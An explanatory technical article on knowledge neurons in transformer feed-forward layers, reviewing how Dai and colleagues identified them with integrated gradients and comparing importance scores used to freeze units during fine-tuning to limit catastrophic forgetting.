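# Knowledge neurons in transformer feed-forward layers and freezing them to prevent forgetting

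## Feed-forward layers, fine-tuning and forgetting

A knowledge neuron is a hidden unit in a transformer language model whose activation measurably raises the probability of the correct answer to a factual prompt, such as a request for the capital of Ireland. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) introduced the concept and a method for finding these units. When a language model is trained further on new material, it tends to lose facts that it used to state correctly. If each fact were stored in a few identifiable units, engineers could prevent this loss by freezing those units and training the rest of the model.

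### Inside a transformer block

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each token that might come next. Inside the model, each token has a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. The model is a stack of blocks with the same layout, and each block changes every token's vector twice. First, an attention layer adds a result computed from the vectors of the surrounding tokens. This lets the word "Ireland" affect a prediction several words later. Then a feed-forward layer, which many papers call an "MLP layer", adds a result computed from that token's vector alone.

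The attention and feed-forward layers each add their output to a running total for each token, called the residual stream. After the last block, the model multiplies this total by an output matrix, which has one row per token in the vocabulary, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities.

In its plain form the feed-forward layer consists of two matrices with a simple function between them:

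$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{up}}\,x)$$

Here $x$ is the token's residual stream vector, with $d$ entries. The formula omits constant bias terms and the rescaling that most models first apply to $x$. $W_{\text{up}}$ turns $x$ into a longer list of $d_m$ numbers, and $\sigma$ acts on each number separately, for instance by setting negative ones to zero. $W_{\text{down}}$ then brings the list back to length $d$. Each of the $d_m$ numbers in the middle is a hidden unit, or neuron.

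Most current models use a gated version. Noam Shazeer tried out several in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), and one of them, SwiGLU, has become standard: *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among its users. In the notation of *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) it is

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\left[\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\right]$$

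where $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry and $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$ is close to zero for very negative $z$ and close to $z$ for large positive $z$. A hidden unit is now the product of two numbers. If the gate is near zero, the unit contributes almost nothing, whatever the other number is.

### The layer as a memory

The plain formula looks different when one writes it out unit by unit. Let $k_i$ be the $i$-th row of $W_{\text{up}}$ and $v_i$ the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{down}}$. Then

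$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d_m} \sigma(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

The dot product $k_i \cdot x$ is large when $x$ points in the same direction as $k_i$, so $k_i$ works as a template for a certain kind of input. The layer then adds $v_i$ to the residual stream in proportion to the match. This makes the layer a lookup table with soft matching, which is why $k_i$ is called the key vector of unit $i$ and $v_i$ its value vector. For example, a unit would store a fact in a plain sense if its key vector matched any residual stream that carried both "Ireland" and "capital", and its value vector raised the score of "Dublin".

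In the gated form, each unit has two input vectors, $g_i$ and $u_i$, and contributes $\mathrm{SiLU}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x)\,v_i$. The unit can still be interpreted as a key and a value, but the key is now a pair of vectors, and the unit can subtract its value vector $v_i$ as well as add it.

This description follows from algebra, so it holds for any weights, including random ones. To find out what the keys respond to in a trained network, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 hidden units per layer. They picked 160 key vectors at random, collected the 25 sentence openings that activated each one most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Patterns in the lower layers were mostly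 shallow. For example, one key in the first layer responds to text that ends in "substitutes". Patterns in the higher layers were more often about subject matter, and a key in the last layer responds to text about television shows.

The results for value vectors were weaker. Geva and colleagues multiplied each one by the output matrix to see which token scored highest, then checked whether that token came next in the passage that best matched the unit's key. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never did. In higher layers the agreement rose to only 3.5%, though that is thousands of times the chance rate. Units also act in combination. A typical input activates between 10% and 50% of the units in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top-scoring token was not the top token of any single value vector.

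A follow-up by Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, applied a looser test to value vectors, checking whether the 30 tokens that each vector promotes most have anything in common. Annotators could link 55.1% of those tokens to a concept in the same Wikipedia model and 37% in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, compared with 22.7% and 16% for random vectors. One GPT-2 vector promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". Strengthening ten chosen value vectors cut the toxicity of GPT-2's output by almost half, so the vectors' content affects what the model writes.

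This is decent evidence that hidden units respond to recognisable inputs and push towards recognisable outputs, but much weaker evidence that they store facts. Television shows and hot drinks are topics, and nobody in either study checked whether a unit linked a particular subject to a particular answer. Dai and colleagues took that further step, starting from the key-value reading and hypothesising that factual knowledge is stored in these memories.

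Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model often used in fine-tuning experiments, has 32 layers with 14,336 feed-forward hidden units each, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), so there are 458,752 units to search. The residual stream has 4,096 entries, so each unit has 4,096 weights in each of the three feed-forward matrices, or 12,288 altogether. The feed-forward layers therefore hold 5.64 billion weights, about 70% of the model's 8.03 billion. That total includes the attention layers and the two vocabulary matrices, whose dimensions *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) lists for a model of the same layout.

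Newer models of this size have similar numbers of units. The layer counts and widths in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) give 442,368 units for Qwen 3 8B and 393,216 for Qwen 3.5 9B. Mixture-of-experts models, which have many small feed-forward networks in each layer and use a few of them per token, have far more. Qwen 3 30B-A3B has about 4.7 million units, and each token passes through a sixteenth of them.

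### Fine-tuning and forgetting

Training a language model means lowering its loss $L$, a number that is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that actually comes next. The gradient $\nabla L$ contains one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose. Gradient descent moves all the weights $\theta$ a small step the other way, and then repeats this on the next batch of text:

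$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. In practice most people use AdamW, which keeps a running average $\hat m$ of each weight's gradient and another, $\hat v$, of the gradient squared, and changes the weight by

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\left(\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon} + \lambda\theta\right)$$

with a tiny constant $\epsilon$ and a term $\lambda\theta$ that pulls weights towards zero. The division has an odd consequence, which Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, spell out: a weight whose gradient keeps the same sign moves by nearly the full $\eta$ at every step, even if the gradient itself is minute. Faint but persistent pushes can therefore carry a weight a long way.

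Pretraining does this over an enormous general body of text. Fine-tuning is further training of the finished model on something narrower, such as medical exam questions or examples of how to follow instructions. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheaper method that keeps each original matrix $W_0$ fixed and trains only an addition to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

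$B$ is tall and thin, $A$ is short and wide, and their shared inner dimension is the rank. For one feed-forward matrix in Llama 3.1 8B, rank 16 means training 294,912 numbers instead of 58.7 million.

Catastrophic forgetting happens when a model loses, during later training, abilities or facts it showed before. The literature goes back to work by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, which Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) cite as an early source in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. The literature covers image classifiers and game-playing systems as well as language models.

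Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) describe an example in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. The original model correctly answers that Milan is in Italy. It is then fine-tuned on invented places with city-like names, including "Bergadena" (a splice of Bergamo and Pasadena), which the training data put in Greece. Afterwards the model places Milan in Greece, although none of the new facts concerned Milan. With a million invented places that had city-like names, accuracy on facts the model used to get right fell by 39 percentage points. When random identifiers such as `Loc_fcfb46ee` replaced the names, the drop stayed between 0 and 4 points.

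The key-value picture gives a neat account of this. Treat the network as one big memory in which each place has a key $k$ and each country an output direction $u$. To first order, a gradient step on the Bergadena example changes the score of "Greece" as an answer for Milan by

$$\eta\,\langle u_{\text{Greece}},\, u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar u\rangle \;\langle k_{\text{Bergadena}},\, k_{\text{Milan}}\rangle$$

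where $\bar u$ is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. The last factor measures how similar the two keys are. City-like names have keys that resemble Milan's, so Milan gets a share of every update, while the random identifiers overlap with it much less. Kaplan and colleagues mean this as an idealisation of how the whole network behaves, and they do not pin the memory to any particular feed-forward layer.

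Models also forget real facts. In their main experiment, Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned models on 8,000 facts that the model already answered reliably and 8,000 that it did not know, then tracked accuracy on a separate set of reliably answered facts left out of training. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on this held-out set peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the new facts. Llama 3.1 8B ended at around 85%, but stayed above 95% when the training data contained only familiar facts, which is good evidence that the new facts caused the forgetting, not fine-tuning itself. Zorik Gekhman and colleagues had already reported in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) that wrong answers increase linearly as a model learns unfamiliar examples.

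LoRA leaves every original weight unchanged, but it reduces forgetting only a little. In the Qwen experiment, the final score on the held-out set was 83.4% with the better of two LoRA ranks, against 78.0% with full fine-tuning. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Saying*, used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B on medical exam questions and saw its score on TriviaQA, a general trivia test, drop from 65.03 to 43.95. Part of that drop was due to style, since 77.3% of a sample of 300 lost answers were too wordy or in the wrong format. Forgetting can still occur with LoRA because the trained model computes with $W_0 + BA$, which behaves differently from $W_0$.

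Researchers measure forgetting in several ways, and the numbers do not convert into one another. Kaplan and colleagues count questions that the model no longer answers correctly. Han and colleagues measure how much the loss rises on the old kind of text, which covers much more than facts. For single facts, Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, track a margin, the gap in log-probability between the correct answer $y^*$ and its strongest rival:

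$$Y = \log p(y^* \mid x) - \max_{y \neq y^*} \log p(y \mid x)$$

The model forgets the fact when the margin $Y$ drops below zero. For Milan, this happens when Greece overtakes Italy as the model's answer. The margin can shrink for a long time before the answer changes, so accuracy scores can fail to show damage that has already begun.

### The argument for freezing

The proposed remedy is to score every hidden unit by its importance to the facts worth keeping, then fine-tune with a gradient mask that multiplies the gradient to the highest-scoring units' weights by zero. This should preserve the facts while the rest of the model learns, but only if five conditions hold.

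1. A score can find the units that a fact depends on. If it picks units that respond to the wording of the prompt, the mask protects the wrong weights.
2. Those units hold the fact. Dependence alone does not establish this, because a lamp depends on its switch and the light is not stored there.
3. Forgetting is the overwriting of those units. There are other candidates: Han and colleagues trace much of the forgetting in their experiments to the output matrix, which lies outside the feed-forward layers altogether.
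4. Blocking the gradients to those units keeps what they do. A unit's activation depends on $x$ as well as on its own weights, and $x$ comes from earlier layers that may still be changing.
5. The remaining weights have room for the new material. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, found that models pretrained close to saturation could not take in new information without overwriting what they had learned before.

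## How knowledge neurons were defined and found

Dai and colleagues, at Peking University and Microsoft Research, looked for facts in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT takes a sentence with one word blanked out and predicts the missing word from the words on both sides, whereas later models continue a text. Researchers can therefore test it on a fact with a fill-in-the-blank sentence, or cloze prompt, such as "The capital of Ireland is __". The version they studied has 12 layers with 3,072 hidden units each, or 36,864 units to search. The team posted its results in 2021 and published them in May 2022 at ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference.

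Each fact in the study consists of a subject, a relation and an answer, such as Ireland, capital and Dublin. The facts came from ParaRel, a dataset for which experts wrote several sentence templates per relation. Templates for the language of a creative work include "The language of [X] is [Y]" and "[X] was a [Y]-language work". Dai and colleagues dropped every relation with fewer than four templates, which left 34 relations, 27,738 facts and 253,448 prompts, about nine per fact.

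### The score

Take one prompt $x$ and one hidden unit at the position of the blank. Let $\bar w$ be the unit's actual activation, and let $P_x(a)$ be the probability that BERT gives to the correct answer when the researcher sets this activation to $a$ and lets the rest of the model run as usual. The unit's score is

$$\mathrm{Attr}(w) = \bar w \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P_x(\alpha \bar w)}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

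As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the activation rises from zero to its actual value, and the integral adds up the gradients along the way. A computer cannot evaluate this exactly, so Dai and colleagues used a sum with 20 steps:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(w) \approx \frac{\bar w}{20} \sum_{k=1}^{20} \frac{\partial P_x\!\left(\tfrac{k}{20}\bar w\right)}{\partial w}$$

This is an application of integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced to find which pixels or words drive a network's output. A plain gradient takes less compute, but it fails where the output has levelled off. The paper gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$. Moving from $x=0$ to $x=2$ raises $f$ from 0 to 1, but the curve is flat at $x=2$, so the gradient there is zero and attributes none of the rise to $x$. Probabilities also flatten as they approach 1. For a fact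 to which BERT assigns a probability near 1, the plain gradient would be tiny for every unit, including the units that produce that high probability.

*How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) had already extended integrated gradients from inputs to hidden units, and *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) made the calculation faster. Both methods move the network's input from a baseline to its actual value, which changes the hidden activations. Dai and colleagues instead scaled the activations directly, so they did not need to choose a neutral sentence as a baseline.

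For a single unit, the integral has a simple value. By the chain rule, $\bar w\,\partial P_x(\alpha\bar w)/\partial w$ is the derivative of $P_x(\alpha \bar w)$ with respect to $\alpha$, and integrating a derivative gives the difference between the endpoints:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(w) = P_x(\bar w) - P_x(0)$$

A unit's score is how much zeroing it lowers the answer's probability. If zeroing a unit lowers the probability of "Dublin" from 0.60 to 0.50, the unit scores 0.10, regardless of how the probability varies at intermediate activations.

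### One unit or a whole layer?

As written, the formula is a wasteful way to get this number, since it needs 20 runs per unit, while zeroing the unit and running the model once more gives the drop exactly. The reported running time suggests that the team instead scaled all the units of a layer together. Identifying the units for a fact with nine prompts took 13.3 seconds on average on Nvidia V100 chips. Scaling each unit separately would require $36{,}864 \times 20 \times 9$, or 6.6 million, passes through the model, which is about half a million per second. Scaling a layer's units together requires only $12 \times 20 \times 9 = 2{,}160$, because one backward pass gives the gradient for every unit in the layer.

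If all 3,072 units in a layer rise from zero together, the identity above holds only for the sum of their scores, which equals the drop from zeroing all of them at once. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. A single unit's score can differ a lot from the effect of zeroing that unit alone.

Suppose the output is $\min(w_1, w_2)$, with $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 3$. Zeroing either unit takes the output from 1 to 0, so each would score 1 by itself. When both rise together, $w_1$ is always the smaller one, so it receives the whole score and $w_2$ receives 0. A mask built on these scores would leave the second unit unprotected, even though the output drops to 0 without it.

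Layer scaling works better when one unit can substitute for another. Suppose the output is $\min(1, w_1 + w_2)$ and both activations are 1. Zeroing one unit changes nothing because the other is enough, so each scores zero when scaled alone. When they are scaled together, each scores 0.5. These scores are arguably more useful for protecting facts, since a later change to both units would do damage that neither single-unit test predicts.

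### Keeping the units that several phrasings share

A unit can raise the probability of "Dublin" because it responds to the grammar of one sentence. Dai and colleagues call such units false positives and tried to remove them by comparing different phrasings of the same fact. For each phrasing, they selected the units that scored above 20% of the highest score. They then kept only the units selected for a large enough share of the phrasings. For each relation, they started with a required share of 70% and raised or lowered it in steps of 5 percentage points until the average number of units per fact was between two and five.

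"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" reports an average of 4.13 units per fact, or about 0.01% of the total. The number is low partly because the procedure adjusts its filter until few units remain, though it is often taken as a sign that BERT stores facts in very few places.

The filter can also pass units that are not specific to the fact. All the phrasings of a fact have the same subject and answer, and many share keywords, as the two "language" templates do. A unit that promotes city names in general, or "Dublin" whenever Ireland comes up, would therefore pass. Prompts that express a different fact in the same words would help to catch such units. The maintainers of *knowledge-neurons*, an open-source replication of the study, list such negative examples among the features they still want to add.

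### What the units did in BERT

Most of the units were in the top layers. The fact linking Ireland and Dublin had two, unit 2141 in layer 9 and unit 1122 in layer 10. The fact that Kuwait is in Asia had four, in layers 6, 9 and 10. Little computation remains between the top layers and the output, so units there can affect an answer directly and may therefore get higher scores when the score is based on the answer's probability.

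As a baseline, Dai and colleagues applied the same filtering to units ranked by activation alone, which gave 3.96 units per fact. Two facts with the same relation shared an average of 1.23 units under integrated gradients and 2.85 under the baseline. Two facts with different relations shared 0.09 and 1.92, respectively. The integrated-gradients units are therefore much more specific, but not fully specific to single facts. A unit shared by the facts about Ireland's and France's capitals cannot by itself determine which city the model names.

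The main experiment changed the activations of each fact's knowledge neurons and measured the probability of the correct answer. Setting the activations to zero lowered that probability by 29.03% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31.17%. With the baseline neurons, the probability fell by 1.47% when activations were set to zero and by 1.27% when they were doubled. These are relative changes, so a 29% fall would take an answer's probability from 0.60 to 0.43. The correct answer can easily remain BERT's top prediction after such a fall, and the suppression results do not include how often BERT's answer changed.

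The experiment confirms that the scoring works, but it is a less independent test than it looks. The score already estimates how much zeroing units lowers the probability, so zeroing high-scoring units should lower it. The most active units are also a weak baseline, because they tend to be active on any text.

A second test used sentences that had not been used to choose the units. Dai and colleagues collected 210,217 texts from Bing that contained both a fact's subject and its answer, and blanked out the answer. A control group of 266,020 texts contained the subject, with a random word blanked out. The units' average activation was 0.485 in the first group, 0.019 in the control group and −0.018 on random prompts. The baseline units averaged between 2.2 and 2.5 on all three.

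This comparison is confounded because BERT had to produce the answer only in the first group, so units that promote city names would show the same pattern. The individual examples are more persuasive because the blank is always "Dublin". The two Irish units had an average activation of 6.36 on a sentence about a trip to Dublin that describes it as Ireland's capital and largest city, and 1.27 on one that describes it as an iconic destination.

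### Rewriting and erasing facts

Dai and colleagues also edited the weights. To change a fact, they took its knowledge neurons, left out those that 10% or more of the facts with the same relation shared, and altered the value vectors of the rest:

$$v_i \leftarrow v_i - t + 8t'$$

Here $t$ is the embedding of the old answer (the vector that represents the word in the model), and $t'$ is the embedding of the new one. They tested this on ten facts per relation, each time with a random new answer of the same type, such as another city. BERT's answer changed in 48.5% of all cases and matched the intended new answer in 34.4%. When they edited the same number of random units instead, the figures were 4.7% and 0%.

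This is good evidence that the units are active on the right prompts and can steer the answer, but it does not establish that their value vectors held the old answer. The edit writes a large multiple of the new word's embedding into a unit that is already firing, which could override an answer that came from somewhere else.

To erase a relation, they picked the 20 units that appeared most often among its facts and set their value vectors to zero. They measured recall by perplexity, the inverse of the typical probability of the correct word, so higher perplexity means worse recall.

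| Erased relation | Its facts, before | Its facts, after | Other relations, before | Other relations, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450.0 | 2,996.0 | 120.3 | 121.6 |
| Country of citizenship | 28.0 | 38.3 | 143.6 | 149.5 |
| Occupation | 2,279.0 | 5,202.0 | 120.1 | 125.3 |
| Work location | 58.0 | 140.0 | 138.0 | 151.9 |

The damage is selective, with increases of 37% to 141% for the chosen relation and 1% to 10% for the others. But "erasing" overstates the effect. For citizenship, the typical probability of the right answer fell from about 1 in 28 to 1 in 38. For places of birth and occupations, BERT gave the right answer a probability below 1 in 1,000 even before the edit, so there was little knowledge to erase.

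The experiments show that the units influence the answer, but not whether the fact is stored in them or would be lost if they were removed. All of these results would also occur if an attention layer retrieved "Dublin" from somewhere else and the units only amplified it. Dai and colleagues called their tests a proof of concept. They noted that they had used only cloze prompts with one-word answers and had hardly explored how knowledge neurons interact.

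### From BERT to generative models

Models such as GPT-2 and Llama continue a text, so the answer has to come at the end of the prompt, but many ParaRel templates put it elsewhere. *knowledge-neurons* extended the method to GPT-2 and to GPT-Neo, a family of open models with up to 2.7 billion parameters, by scoring units at the last position of the prompt. Its results for BERT resemble the original ones, except that suppressing neurons affected supposedly unrelated facts a little more. The maintainers suspect that some of these were the same fact under another label.

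The repository's example prompts show how loosely people can apply the filter. They are meant to express one fact, that Paris is the capital of France, but they include sentences about the location of the Eiffel Tower and France's most populous city. Units that several of these prompts share may have more to do with the word "Paris" than with capitals.

Long answers are a further complication, because a name often spans several tokens. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) computes a score for each of the answer's $m$ tokens and takes the average, as the repository also does:

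$$\mathrm{Attr}(w) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \bar w_k \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P_k(\alpha \bar w_k)}{\partial w_k}\, d\alpha$$

$P_k$ is the probability of the $k$-th token of the answer, given the question and the tokens the model has generated so far, and $\bar w_k$ is the unit's activation at that point. According to *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2026), a common alternative is to add up the tokens' log-probabilities and apply integrated gradients to the total.

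The two versions can rank units differently. If removing a unit halves the probability of the first token in a three-token answer from 0.6 to 0.3 and doesn't affect the other two tokens, the unit's average score is 0.1 and its log-probability score is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If the probability instead falls from 0.06 to 0.03, the average score is only 0.01, but the log-probability score is the same.

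In both versions, later tokens can add units that have little to do with the fact. Li and colleagues give the example of "France" split into "F", "ran" and "ce". Once the model has produced "F" and "ran", it can complete the word largely from spelling. Integrated gradients also pick up units for spelling. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) used them to find such units, taking the top 1% for each character position in a token.

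The 2024 work on factual recall tested Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on questions that require two facts, such as who chairs the company that makes the Holden Caprice. ChatGPT wrote at least five phrasings of each fact. A unit had to appear in just over 20% of the phrasings, a looser filter than Dai and colleagues used, and this left 22 to 28 units per fact on average. The experimenters then suppressed the units for both facts in questions the model had answered correctly, and amplified them in questions it had answered wrongly.

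| Model | Units per fact | Correct answers lost | Lost with random units | Wrong answers fixed | Fixed with random units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 22.3 | 77.3% | 9.0% | 31.1% | 2.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 26.4 | 63.9% | 25.5% | 35.0% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 28.3 | 91.6% | 3.7% | 38.1% | 0.9% |

This is stronger evidence of influence than the BERT experiments because it includes counts of changed answers and a comparison with the counts for random units. The high random figures for Llama 2 suggest that the model only narrowly favored many of its answers, so almost any disturbance could change them.

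However, the models could still recall some of the facts with these units suppressed. When the prompt included worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, Llama 2 lost only 32.1% of its correct answers, Mistral 50.5% and Llama 3 65.9%. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* attributes this to self-repair, in which other parts of the model compensate for the suppressed units. If so, those parts also have access to the facts, and a mask that covers only the highest-scoring units would not protect those parts.

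A small check in the same work tested whether the units simply promote a word. It took 26 units for the fact that Paris is France's capital and measured their activation on several sentences that the models all completed with "Paris". In Llama 2, the average activation was about 2.0 when the sentence was about France's capital and 1.1 to 1.4 when it was about the Louvre, the Seine or the Eiffel Tower. The other two models showed the same pattern. The units therefore respond to the relation, but they are also quite active when the answer is Paris for another reason. The check covered only one fact, so it doesn't show how typical the result is.

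The search also takes a lot of computation at scale. Finding the units took 96 GPU hours per model on Nvidia A100 chips, so an engineer who wanted to protect a large body of facts would need considerable GPU time before fine-tuning.

*Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) uses Dai and colleagues' score to find units that carry knowledge about social bias, then strengthens them to make a model less biased. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) uses a multilingual variant that starts from a baseline vector instead of zero. For a single unit, the score is the drop in the correct answer's probability when the unit is reset to its baseline value. This makes more sense than resetting to zero if the unit is normally active, because zero would be an unusual state for it. Li and colleagues object that the correct answer's probability is misleading by itself, because a unit can raise the probabilities of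 right and wrong answers together. Their score therefore compares the correct option with three wrong ones in multiple-choice questions.

One replication on a generative model gave the opposite of the original result. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) applied the method to the last layer of GPT-2 Small with 20 factual prompts and zeroed the 20 highest-ranked units for each. The correct answer's probability rose for 17 prompts, and the average change across all 20 was an increase of 8 percentage points. If a unit's score were the drop in probability from zeroing it alone, zeroing any single top-scoring unit would lower the correct answer's probability. The reversal could come from interactions among the 20 units or from a ranking that ignores whether a score is positive or negative. Anyone who wants to freeze these units therefore has reason to test suppression on their own model before trusting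 the ranking.

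## Other importance scores and what each counts as a neuron

Integrated gradients takes a long time to run on a large body of facts, so several fine-tuning methods use scores that are faster to compute. Some estimate the effect of removing a unit. Others measure how much a small change in a weight affects the model, or how steadily a unit fires. Papers also use "neuron" for different objects, so two methods that each freeze "the top 10% of neurons" can leave quite different parts of the model free to change.

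### Activation and gradient

The simplest score is the activation itself. Unit $i$ adds $h_i v_i$ to the residual stream, where $h_i$ is its activation and $v_i$ its value vector. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, average the size of this contribution over the $T$ tokens of a text:

$$A_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} |h_{i,t}|\,\lVert v_i\rVert$$

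One forward pass gives the score for every unit, but a large contribution may have nothing to do with the answer. In Dai and colleagues' BERT baseline, about half of the most active units were the same for two unrelated facts.

Multiplying the activation by the gradient brings the answer in. If $P$ is the probability of the correct answer as a function of the unit's activation, then

$$P(h_i) - P(0) \approx h_i\,\frac{\partial P}{\partial h_i}$$

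The left side is the drop in probability when the unit is removed. The right side estimates this drop by assuming that the slope at the actual activation stays constant all the way to zero. If we use the loss instead of the probability, the same product with its sign reversed estimates how much the loss would rise. One forward and one backward pass are enough to score every unit in the model.

The straight-line estimate, activation times gradient, can be badly wrong. Suppose a unit has activation 4, and the probability of the right answer rises steadily by 0.8 as the activation goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. The slope at 4 is zero, so activation times gradient is $4 \times 0 = 0$, although zeroing the unit would lower the probability by 0.8. Integrated gradients averages the slope from 0 to 4, so it gives $4 \times 0.8 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 0.8$. Activation times gradient can also be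 too high. If the probability stays flat until the activation reaches 3, then rises steadily by 0.8 as it goes from 3 to 4, the slope at 4 is 0.8 and the score is $4 \times 0.8 = 3.2$, although a probability can't change by more than 1.

Integrated gradients needs enough steps to get such cases right. Wang, Ping and colleagues use 7 steps for a related score in *LoKI*, a fine-tuning method. In the first example, only one of the 7 steps would fall on the rising part, and the sum would be 0.46 instead of 0.8.

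Changing the score can also reverse a finding. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) used gradient times activation to look for language-specific units in 17 models. It reliably located them for Chinese but not for English, and a different score gave the opposite asymmetry.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, are a more thorough way to deal with units that work together. Let $M$ be the set of all units and $V(S)$ the model's performance when only the units in $S$ are working. Then

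$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq M\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|M|-|S|-1)!}{|M|!}\,\big[V(S\cup\{i\}) - V(S)\big]$$

This is the average improvement when unit $i$ joins, over all the orders in which one could switch the units on. In the earlier example of $\min(w_1, w_2)$, where scaling the two activations together gave scores of 1 and 0, each unit gets 0.5. The drawback is the amount of computation, since each of $N$ units requires tests on $2^{N-1}$ sets. Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang (2026), in *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning*, therefore sample random orders and concentrate on the units near the cut-off. They did this for image classifiers with a few thousand convolutional filters, which they count as neurons, whereas Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 hidden units.

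### Scores for single weights

SNIP, a pruning score from 2019, applies the straight-line estimate to each weight $w$ separately. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment via Constrained Knowledge Unlearning*, use it to choose what to freeze while they train a model to forget harmful material. They average over a dataset:

$$I(w) = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\,w\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial w}\right|$$

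The absolute value comes before the average, so the calculation needs a separate gradient for each example.

SNIP is closely related to activation times gradient. For a single token, let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the feed-forward layer's output. The gradient for the $r$-th entry of value vector $v_i$ is then $g_r h_i$, and

$$\sum_r v_{i,r}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_{i,r}} = h_i\,(v_i \cdot g) = h_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i}$$

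SNIP takes the absolute value of each weight's score, so two entries in a value vector can both score highly even if their effects cancel. Without the absolute value, the scores along the vector would add up to the unit's activation times gradient. SNIP also gives the same score to a weight that supports the right answer and one that opposes it equally, so a mask could protect weights that contribute to the model's mistakes.

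Fisher information measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to small changes. The version that researchers can afford on a large model, the diagonal one, has one number per weight:

$$F_j = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y\mid x)}{\partial \theta_j}\right)^2\right]$$

If each weight moves by a small amount $\delta_j$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's old and new output distributions is roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j F_j\,\delta_j^2$, ignoring interactions between weights. This divergence is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

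Fisher information suits freezing better than a removal score such as SNIP does, because fine-tuning usually makes small changes to weights and seldom removes them. Suppose that on one example, the first weight is 0.001 with a gradient of 5, and the second is 1 with a gradient of 0.1. SNIP multiplies each weight by its gradient, which gives 0.005 and 0.1, so it ranks the second higher. Fisher information uses the squared gradients, 25 and 0.01, so it ranks the first higher. If fine-tuning then moves both weights by 0.01, the loss changes by about 0.05 through the first and 0.001 through the second.

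Computing Fisher information takes one backward pass per example and requires storing one number per weight. It shares a weakness with activation times gradient. Gradients are small for the facts the model knows best, so those facts contribute least to the score.

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (2024) compared 200 neurons that had high diagonal Fisher scores for a network's first task with 200 random ones. As the network learned further tasks, the high-scoring neurons' weights changed by 0.05 on average and the random neurons' weights by 0.36. If important weights also barely change when a language model is fine-tuned, freezing them would make little difference.

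### Stability across prompts

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron-Guided Fine-Tuning*, score units by how little their activation varies. They run every prompt in the fine-tuning dataset through the model once, record each unit's activation at the last token, and divide the standard deviation by the mean:

$$R_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i + \epsilon}$$

A unit qualifies if its coefficient of variation, $R_i$, is below 0.10 and its activation is positive. The method needs no gradients, but it doesn't measure whether a unit affects the answer.

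The cut-off on $R_i$ also tends to exclude units for individual facts. Suppose a unit has activation 5 on the one prompt in 100 that mentions Ireland, and 0 on the rest. Its mean is 0.05 and its standard deviation is 0.5, so $R_i$ is 10, a hundred times the cut-off. A unit that alternates between 1.9 and 2.1 passes with an $R_i$ of 0.05, even though it adds almost the same vector to the residual stream whatever the prompt is about.

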